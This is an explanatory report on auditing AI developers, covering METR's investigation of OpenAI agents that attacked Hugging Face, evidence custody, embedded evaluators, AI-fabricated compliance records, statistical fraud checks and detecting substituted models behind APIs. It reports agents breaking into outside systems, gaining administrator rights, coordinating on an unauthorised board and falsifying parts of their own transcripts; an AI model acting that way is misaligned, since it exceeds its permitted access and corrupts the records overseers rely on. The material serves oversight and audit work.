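According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that AI companies should log incidents in which agents defy their developers' intentions and should allow deeper investigation of the worst ones. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and describe it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

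OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days on site in total. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI selected and supplied the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts supplied | How OpenAI selected them | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Unknown at the time |
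| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same search | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added agents whose transcripts mentioned the main message board | A little over 90% |

The investigators learned only on their second visit how OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts. By then they could check the selection against a copy of the unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI had supplied the copy, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those fifteen.

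On 3 August, OpenAI turned down a request for broader data, saying that this would take substantial extra time, and chose to publish with the gaps described. The investigators warned in the draft they gave OpenAI on 7 August that they could be missing important events because their transcripts covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of them and, allowing for missed matches, estimated the true share at roughly 30%. After the warning, it also collected 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, using a simpler search close to the one they had proposed.

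They then repeated the test with 100 messages from the whole board. They found the exact action behind 93 messages, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports a figure above 95%, because if 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of at most one miss in 100 would have been about 4%.

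### What the investigators could not check

The completeness test compared two records that both came from OpenAI. If someone had removed an agent's messages from the board and withheld its transcript, the test would not have revealed the loss. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI did this. But OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out. The test also could not detect an agent that had never used the board.

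If OpenAI had hashed the file on 20 July and sent the hash to METR at once, the investigators could have checked that the file they received at the end of the month matched the one OpenAI had collected. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

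According to METR, the agents themselves had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Even a perfect chain of custody would have preserved the falsified passages.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected one. It also noticed that the model tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check.

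### OpenAI's right to redact

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

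At the top of the published report, the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can hold the investigators accountable if this proves false, although they can't check it themselves. The statement is also an improvement on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post (METR, 2026).

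### The dispute over independence

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms can't be called independent. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, their later breach of OpenAI's systems, and whether OpenAI had responded well. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

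The investigators argue that outsiders had unusually broad access at an early stage. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit for running the analysis model tenfold and supplied more data when they showed that the first set was inadequate. METR took no payment apart from credits, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

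Both sides are right about different parts of the inquiry. The findings on how the agents cooperated are fairly well supported because the investigators measured and disclosed what was missing. Their right to publish that limitation probably helped them get the rest of the transcripts. The public has mainly OpenAI's word for the company's own conduct. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that in its own report, published the same day, OpenAI admits to inadequate monitoring but omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR did not see that report beforehand, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

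### How air-accident investigators get their evidence

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. It may move wreckage only for a few reasons, such as rescuing people. NTSB investigators can enter the site, inspect company records and issue subpoenas. They read the recorders in their own laboratory and decide who tests each part and how. Internationally, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention also gives investigators unhampered access to the wreckage and recorders.

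The board still needs the manufacturer's help, because few outsiders know an engine as well as its designers. It lets companies help gather facts, but they don't write the analysis or determine the cause. The board can publish a trade secret if safety requires it, after hearing the owner's objections. The law prohibits it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish relevant parts of the transcript.

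METR's reliance on OpenAI's staff was normal for a technical investigation, but it was unusual that OpenAI chose the evidence, set the dates and could remove text from the result. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would need the power to order a company to freeze its logs on the day of an incident. Air crashes are also easier to investigate because everyone knows when one has happened, whereas OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

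### The embedded evaluators promised in September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited anonymous sources who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

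On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

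OpenAI followed on 16 November with four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. The table compares the two most detailed arrangements with METR's August investigation.

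| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Sets supplied by OpenAI, some on request | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Material for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Access to staff | Nine researchers | Not specified | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
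| Redactions | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the limits on Apollo's access. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, it couldn't report that a log had gone missing on an engineer's word alone. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

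Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. That is correct for Apollo's pilot at least, because an assessor limited to agreed claims can't follow a lead the way an employee could. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to the September promise, and closer to read-only access than to an export, which should make it harder to hand over a misleading selection.

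It is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but these continue a series that began a year earlier. All these arrangements are also voluntary. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce records, including some from the periods that METR's investigation excluded.

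## Compliance evidence fabricated with generative AI

A chain of custody starts when somebody collects a record, so it can't show whether the record was fabricated before then, such as minutes a language model wrote for a board meeting that never took place. Companies could already fabricate records without generative AI, and Mitsubishi Electric's plant in Nagasaki used a program to invent inspection figures. Generative AI can also fabricate documents that used to require a patient writer or a skilled forger, such as minutes, policies, screenshots, receipts and test reports.

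### Cost, speed and consistency

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image services to change one field, usually a number, in each of 4,061 pictures of receipts and forms. The altered area typically covered less than 1% of the picture. They put the time at under a second per edit and the cost at about a cent, which comes to about $41 for the whole collection. A language model can also write several pages of fake meeting minutes for a few cents.

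Generative AI's ability to keep fabricated records consistent may matter more to an auditor than how cheaply it produces them. A developer might claim that its safety committee discussed a failed test before releasing a model, and supply the minutes, the slides, the invitation, a follow-up ticket and a revised policy. Five documents make ten pairs that could contradict each other, and twenty documents make 190. A human forger has to keep every name, date and version number straight, whereas a model that can read the earlier documents can write the next one to agree with them. Agreement between documents, which auditors have traditionally taken as a sign that they are genuine, is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

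Checking documents for inconsistencies still has some value, because AI tools make mistakes too. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replace the name, address and account details in 47 genuine financial documents to create three fictitious loan applicants. Of the 132 edited files that reviewers assessed, 101 contained an identifier that disagreed with another in the same file or elsewhere in the package.

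### How often people submit AI-made documents

The expense-software company AppZen told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had seen that September, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen sells fraud-detection software, and its figure is a share of the fraud it detected, not of all expense claims. The insurer Allianz UK reported a 300% rise in claims with doctored images or documents between 2021–22 and 2022–23, but that count includes ordinary photo editing.

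Individual cases are easier to confirm. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the party that submitted it. It also describes online shoppers who allegedly claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods. The platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were real.

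One practitioner told ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, that he had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him, but he would not have noticed one that did. He argued more convincingly that a firm that approves expense claims without checking them had a problem before AI.

### Experiments with people and software

Four studies measured how well people or software recognise such forgeries. Ren and colleagues hired three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one applicant's file, without telling them that anything was false. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 online annotators to score how realistic receipts looked, and asked five language models whether each receipt was AI-made. Tan and colleagues showed 136 members of the public and four language models photographs of the sort people submit in consumer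 disputes. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran six specialised detectors on 545 photographed documents and AI-made versions of them.

| Who judged | Material | Forgeries caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 loan reviewers (Ren) | 132 edited financial documents | 11% | No genuine files included |
| 30 annotators (Zhang) | 935 AI-made and 300 real receipts | 77% | 12% |
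| Best of 5 language models (Zhang) | The same receipts | 97% | 7% |
| 136 members of the public (Tan) | Receipts and lists only | 71% | 51% |
| 4 language models, on average (Tan) | Images from the hardest of six generators | 6% | 0% |
| Best of 6 detectors (Fu) | Photographed documents | 59% | 5%, fixed in advance |

The loan reviewers caught forgeries only through mismatched identifiers. They raised a well-founded concern about 9 of the 23 files with a contradiction inside the file, but only 5 of the 78 that required comparing one document with another. They raised none about the 31 files without a contradiction. Some also thought that transactions looked cropped or that the background shading was odd, but the genuine statements looked the same. Three reviewers are too few to represent the profession, and a lender would normally check further before approving a loan. Even so, the result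 suggests leaving comparisons between documents to software and having reviewers focus on what the software finds. Simiao Ren works for Scam.ai, which sells detection services, and is also an author of the papers by Zhang and Wu.

People judged receipts very differently in the two studies that included them. Zhang and colleagues had annotators rate appearance and counted any score of three or less out of five as "fake". Tan and colleagues told participants that some pictures might be AI-generated, and the participants then rejected half of the real receipts. The tasks and pictures differed too, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. But an auditor who suspects every receipt could accuse many honest staff.

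The best language model did well on Zhang's receipts largely because it checked the sums. Image generators draw digits without calculating, and the language model reported that the items did not add up to the subtotal on 97% of the AI-made receipts. Among the other models, Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90% of the real receipts, while Llama 4 Scout caught only 11% of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues expect arithmetic to become a weaker clue as image generators improve.

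The four models that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real photograph synthetic in 800 attempts, so a warning from one of them would deserve attention. But its approval would be very weak evidence that a picture is real, because on average the models missed 94% of the pictures from the hardest generator to detect, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Their stated confidence did not help, since it tended to be higher when they were wrong. An AI auditor could have the same weakness with pictures that Dai and colleagues' readers had with altered agent logs.

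### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar files

Specialised detectors look for traces that editing or generation leaves in the pixels. Documents provide less of this evidence than ordinary photographs because much of a page is blank. Fu and colleagues found that the best detector caught 73% of AI-made everyday photographs but only 59% of AI-made documents at the same false-alarm rate. Within documents, areas dense with text gave the clearest signal.

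Performance can also drop sharply when files differ from those the detector was trained on. Wu and colleagues tested DocTamper's detector, designed for altered documents, on the AI-edited receipts and forms. It scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test set, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *DocQT* (2026) reports a similar drop across three sets of documents, partly because the files had undergone different kinds of image compression. The best scores on the three sets were 0.900, 0.418 and 0.259, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed forgeries with false alarms.

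*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between a detector's benchmark results and its performance in everyday use. Before relying on the seller's accuracy figure, an auditor who buys a detector should therefore test it on genuine documents from the company under audit and on known forgeries in the same formats.

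Some kinds of documents are easier to forge with generative AI than others. Vinogradov (2025), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that open-source image models could imitate the general look of identity documents but not the structural details that a forensic examiner checks, and concluded that the danger from these models, when used without modification, may be overestimated. Board minutes are much less protected against forgery because they have no watermark or special typeface to reproduce.

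For minutes and policies, detecting AI-generated text also does not show whether the record is genuine. A company secretary may honestly use a language model to draft minutes from a recording, and a manager can type false minutes by hand. A perfect AI detector would flag the honest minutes and pass the false ones. AI origin is strong evidence of fabrication for a receipt that supposedly came from a till, but for minutes the auditor needs to know whether the meeting took place and what people decided.

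### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that helps companies prepare for security audits. Investors valued it at $300 million in a funding round led by Insight Partners. Its customers mostly wanted SOC 2 reports, which businesses often ask for before they buy software. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked, usually over several months.

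In March 2026, the anonymous accuser DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company Delve produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that merely approved them. The false evidence allegedly included records of board meetings, tests and procedures that never happened. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers who compared notes. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also claimed that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended, and that reports called controls effective when evidence was missing.

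Delve denied the accusations, calling them misleading and inaccurate. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, and that customers choose their own independent auditors, who are responsible for the opinions. It also said that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence were standard templates.

DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 shared nearly identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. Inc. reports that customers had received the spreadsheet by email the previous December, and that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but assured them that their reports' validity was unaffected.

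The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Two honest reports can share many pages because SOC 2 reports restate the same criteria, and start-ups that use the same cloud services often have similar controls. Templates could also explain the repeated mistakes, but not an auditor's conclusion written before the evidence existed, if that happened. An investigator could check for this by comparing each report's version history with the dates on which the customer supplied evidence and the observation period ended.

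The security blog Cyber Matters says it is almost impossible to believe that all 259 Type II reports recorded no security incidents. How unlikely this is depends on what counts as an incident. If each company independently had a 1% chance of one, all 259 reports would be clean about 7% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, the probability of 259 clean reports would be about two in a million.

Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) reported that, in the first days after the accusations, Delve disabled its demo-booking button and Insight Partners removed an article praising the company. Neither step proves the accusations. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, described the situation as unfolding and said such practices were probably not the norm. It is unclear whether any court, regulator or accountancy body has since ruled on the allegations.

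Delve marketed its product as AI-based, but DeepDelver claimed that customers did most of the work by hand with little help from AI. The pages that Delve advertised as tailored by AI were supposedly pre-written and the same for everyone. If so, the affair involved mass-produced paperwork more than generative AI. The accusers compared hundreds of reports and noticed the same sentences, but a language model could have worded each report differently, and the comparison would then have revealed much less.

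### C2PA provenance records

Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers and AI screening with provenance records, which document where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each file. The manifest can record which device or program made the file, what edits followed and whether an AI tool was involved. It also contains a hash of the content. Anyone can check whether the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted certificates.

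Manifests are easy to lose or remove. A screenshot doesn't include the original image's manifest, and many websites strip manifests from uploaded pictures. OpenAI attaches them to images made with ChatGPT but warns that people can remove them by accident or on purpose. An auditor can identify an AI-made receipt if its manifest is still attached, but can't tell from a missing manifest whether a record is genuine, as long as most genuine receipts and reports never had one.

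A valid manifest also doesn't make the content true. If someone photographs a forged certificate with a C2PA camera, the manifest will correctly record that the camera took the picture. The signing device can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera would sign a picture containing material from an unauthenticated one, and it later revoked the certificates. If the audited company's own software signs its minutes, the signature doesn't prove that the minutes are accurate, just as a signature from Sapa's laboratory wouldn't have proved that its records were.

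### Data from the source system

Auditors can avoid many doubtful documents by getting records directly from the systems that hold them. Suppose a developer says that it cancels employees' access to its model weights within a day of their leaving, and offers twenty screenshots of closed tickets as evidence. The auditor could instead get the list of former employees from the payroll provider and the log of cancelled accounts from the login service, and compare the dates for every person on the list. A forger would then have to change records in two systems, perhaps run by different companies, before the auditor asked for them.

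Compliance platforms such as Delve's already promise to collect evidence through direct connections to services like GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Slack. These connections help only if the auditor can see what they returned. A platform could query a test account instead of the real one, or fill gaps with template text, so the auditor should repeat some of the queries independently. Staff with administrator rights may also be able to enter false data at the source, such as a later departure date for a former employee.

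Some events leave little trace in any system. To check whether the safety committee met, the auditor could ask the video-call provider for its record of the meeting and interview the members separately about what they discussed. People forget details, and colleagues can agree on a story, but members have to answer follow-up questions themselves, even if they used a model to generate flawless minutes.

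### Audit rules for electronic documents

American audit rules have started to address part of this problem. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendment covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passes on to its auditor, such as a bank's data file or a customer's order. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and processed it, and must test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over changes work.

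This would help with a bank statement that the finance department altered after it arrived. It would help less with a restaurant receipt that an employee forged before submitting it, because the company's copy would match what the employee submitted. The auditor would need the card transaction or a reply from the restaurant to expose that forgery. Minutes and policies fall under a separate requirement to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces itself.

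Readers of a SOC 2 report have fewer powers than an auditor, but Mondaq's commentary says they can ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, who performed the audit, and what conflicts of interest the auditor had. AI auditors often receive such reports as supporting evidence and should ask the same questions before accepting one in place of their own tests.

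### Invented citations in a Deloitte report

Generative AI can also put false statements into a report when nobody intends to deceive. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model for part of the work. Deloitte repaid part of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said its findings and recommendations had not changed.

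Invented board minutes help whoever presents them because they support the claim the auditor is testing, and few outsiders can check them. The invented references in the Deloitte case did not help Deloitte or the government prove that a particular event had happened, and anyone with a library catalogue could expose them. This difference in who gains matters for penalties, since laws such as section 1519 of the US criminal code require intent.

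If a developer's staff ask a language model to summarise their safety testing and it adds a test that nobody ran, the report is as wrong as if they had made the test up themselves. The auditor should ask for the raw results behind every test the report mentions. If the results for a test are missing, the auditor can't count that test as evidence, and should find out how it got into the report before alleging fraud.

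## Sampling, repeat tests and statistical checks for falsified records

An auditor who asks for the raw results behind a developer's safety tests may receive tens of thousands of files but have time to read only fifty. A random sample can still support a conclusion about the whole collection, provided the developer doesn't know beforehand which files the auditor will pick. Statistical patterns can suggest which files to examine more closely, and the auditor can rerun a test and compare the result with the developer's.

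### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the auditor examines n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | Chance of finding one in a sample of 50 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The size of the collection hardly affects how many records need to be sampled, unless the sample is a large part of it, so 59 records are enough to test for 5% falsification in 10,000 files or in a million. But even if all 59 are clean, many files could still be falsified, since 4% of 10,000 is 400.

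The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the sample has to grow from 59 records to 119. An auditor who only reads the records may recognise fewer than half of the false ones, as most readers did in Dai and colleagues' tests, so the auditor should compare each sampled record with outside evidence.

### Drawing the sample after the checkpoint

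An engineer who learns in advance which 59 records the auditor will read has to correct only those 59. The developer should therefore send the auditor a checkpoint for the whole collection, such as a Merkle root and the number of entries, before anyone draws the sample. The auditor then picks entry numbers at random, and the developer supplies each chosen record with its inclusion proof. The proof fails if the record has changed since the checkpoint. The auditor should also count a missing record as a failure, because otherwise the developer could claim to have lost any record that would reveal a problem.

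The developer and auditor can choose the sample using random numbers from a public source that neither controls, such as a lottery draw held after the checkpoint. The developer then can't predict the sample, and the auditor can show that nobody hand-picked the worst files.

### Benford's law

People who invent figures often spread the first digits too evenly. In many collections of genuine figures, the share that begins with the digit d is close to

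log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many sets of financial figures, about 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Auditors use this pattern, called Benford's law, to screen payments and expense claims. An account that grows by 10% a year helps to explain it. The balance takes more than seven years to go from $1,000 to $2,000 but only about one year to go from $9,000 to $10,000, so on a random date it is much more likely to begin with 1 than with 9.

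Benford's law suits figures that range over several powers of ten and have no fixed minimum or maximum. An agent's payments to suppliers may qualify, but test scores from 0 to 100, invoice numbers and the lengths of replies capped at 400 tokens don't. Honest payments can also fail the test if one price is very common. For example, thousands of $49 subscription charges would produce too many leading 4s. In a sample of 100 payments, the share beginning with 1 often differs by four or five percentage points from the predicted 30.1% through chance alone. In a sample of 100,000, a difference of half a point is statistically significant but may have a trivial cause.

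A forger who knows the law can generate figures that satisfy it with one line of code, so passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. If the figures fail, the auditor has a reason to ask about the payments behind them.

### Results that vary too little

Genuine measurements vary, and people who fabricate data tend to underestimate how much. In *Just Post It*, Simonsohn (2013) describes two frauds that he identified solely from reported averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread). One was by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters, whose results were too similar to one another. Simonsohn then analysed the raw data, which ruled out innocent explanations such as reporting errors and contained further signs of fabrication. Smeesters at first said he had made an honest mistake, but a university committee found him guilty of fraud, according to Discover's *Using Science to Sniff out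 Science That's Too Good to Be True*. Several of his papers have since been retracted.

The same check works on AI evaluations. Suppose a developer reports five runs of a safety test, each on a fresh random set of 500 questions, with an average of 80% safe answers. Chance alone should give the five scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the reported standard deviation is 0.2 points, scores that close would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The auditor should still see the raw answers before accusing anyone, because the calculation doesn't apply if all five runs used the same questions. In that case, a model that answers almost identically each time would get almost identical scores.

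Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, describes other signs that data were made up. In one paper, 25 people in one experiment and 24 in another had supposedly estimated the size of a coin, and the two sorted lists of answers were almost identical. The blog also found ratings of shame and embarrassment that were negatively correlated, although the two feelings normally go together. A forged agent log might have a similar fault, such as long replies that took no more time to generate than short ones.

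### Repeated text and impossible times

Repeated text is more suspicious where people or circumstances should differ, for example if twenty reviewers give their reasons for approval in the same words. Identical sentences drew attention to the alleged Delve reports, but genuine software logs can contain the same message thousands of times.

Some timestamps are impossible or close to it. An entry may name a software version that came out a week later, or a manager may approve a 60-page report four seconds after receiving it. A forger may invent an event at 02:30 local time on a night when the clocks jumped from 02:00 to 03:00. Innocent causes include a wrong clock, mixed-up time zones and a program that writes entries in batches.

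An auditor who runs many such tests will get false alarms. With 20 independent tests that each flag honest records 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An alarm should lead to a request for the raw data, as happened in Simonsohn's cases.

### Rerunning an evaluation

An auditor can also repeat the developer's test, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. To repeat an AI evaluation, the auditor needs the model the developer says it tested, the questions, the settings and the scoring code. A small difference between the results may be due to chance. But if the developer reports 90% safe answers on 500 questions and the auditor gets 85% on another 500 of the same kind, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The developer may have invented the score, published the best of several runs or used a different system prompt, and the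 auditor would have to find out which.

The result also applies only to the model that answered the auditor. If the auditor queries a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), the provider could be answering with a different model.

### Detecting a substituted model behind an API

Without cryptographic proof of which model ran, the auditor has to infer the model's identity from its replies. Substitution appears to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model endpoints at three of the resellers. Eleven failed an identity check based on characteristic replies, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, one Gemini model scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37%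 through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing the identity check supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that one pass doesn't show which model will answer later requests.

A provider might also replace only a fraction of the replies to save money. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, propose a test for this that requires the auditor to have a copy of the claimed model:

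1. The auditor runs each reply through the copy, which gives a probability for every token. An unlikely token has a high surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability.
2. The auditor adds up how far the surprisal exceeds what the copy would expect of its own text, and divides by the expected spread. The resulting score, z, is usually near zero for genuine replies and high for many replies from another model.
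3. Honest providers may use a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness, which shifts all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average roughly zero.
4. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3. The provider fails if there are more than the claimed model would produce under a range of legitimate settings.

The table gives the share of simulated 200-request audits that detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights.

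| Substitute | 10% of replies replaced, short replies | 10% replaced, longer replies | 25% replaced, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% | 7% |

Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But even with 400 requests, the test almost never caught the previous release when that release came from the developer's own platform and wrote longer replies. This is a serious weakness for a safety audit, because the most important substitute to catch may be a closely related version of the approved model, such as one with weaker safety training.

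The test can also flag an honest provider. One company openly adds its own system prompt to every conversation, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Mei and colleagues created the cheating cases themselves by mixing replies from different models, so no provider was trying to evade detection. Testing a model with secret weights would require the developer to let the auditor run a copy.

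*AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in set situations instead of how it writes, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. However, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual questions and send only those to the genuine model. The auditor's questions should therefore look like those of ordinary customers.

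### Audits that the audited party can manipulate

Fairwashing means showing an auditor fair behaviour that a system doesn't keep up elsewhere. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) analyses audits that check whether a system's answers are fair and whether they are plausible for an honest system. Suppose a lender's model would approve 60 of the 100 men on the auditor's list and 40 of the 100 women. If the lender knows how the auditor judges plausibility, perhaps because the auditor relies on a public dataset, it can always pass by submitting a set of answers that is both fair and plausible, as long as one exists.

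Cheating is harder when the auditor has data the lender can't see. The lender has to change at least 20 answers to equalise the approval rates. If the auditor secretly knows which applicants repaid their loans, the lender can't tell which changes will look like mistakes. A larger bias takes more changes to hide, so the auditor is more likely to notice it.

A company could also answer the auditor honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do if the company keeps its answers on the audited cases and changes any others it likes. Let N be the number of answers that would widen the gap between two groups if the company reversed them, B the number of audited cases, and s the size of the larger group. Whichever cases the auditor chooses, the company can widen the gap by at least

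(N − B) / s

as long as N is larger than B. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the audited model approves half of each. The company could approve the other 500 in one group and reject the 500 approved in the other, so N is 1,000. An auditor who checked 100 cases would still leave room for a gap of 90 percentage points.

This is a worst case, because it assumes a model flexible enough to memorise a separate answer for every applicant. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary classifiers, the gaps stayed below the theoretical figure. A later check could also expose the company, which changes 900 of 2,000 answers in the example. If it had committed to all 2,000 beforehand and the auditor then tested ten random cases through a customer's account, the auditor would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one changed answer.

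### Unannounced checks and tips from insiders

That later check works only if the company doesn't recognise it, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to give notice. An audit contract could allow the auditor to test the public product from ordinary accounts at any time and to request internal records at a few hours' notice.

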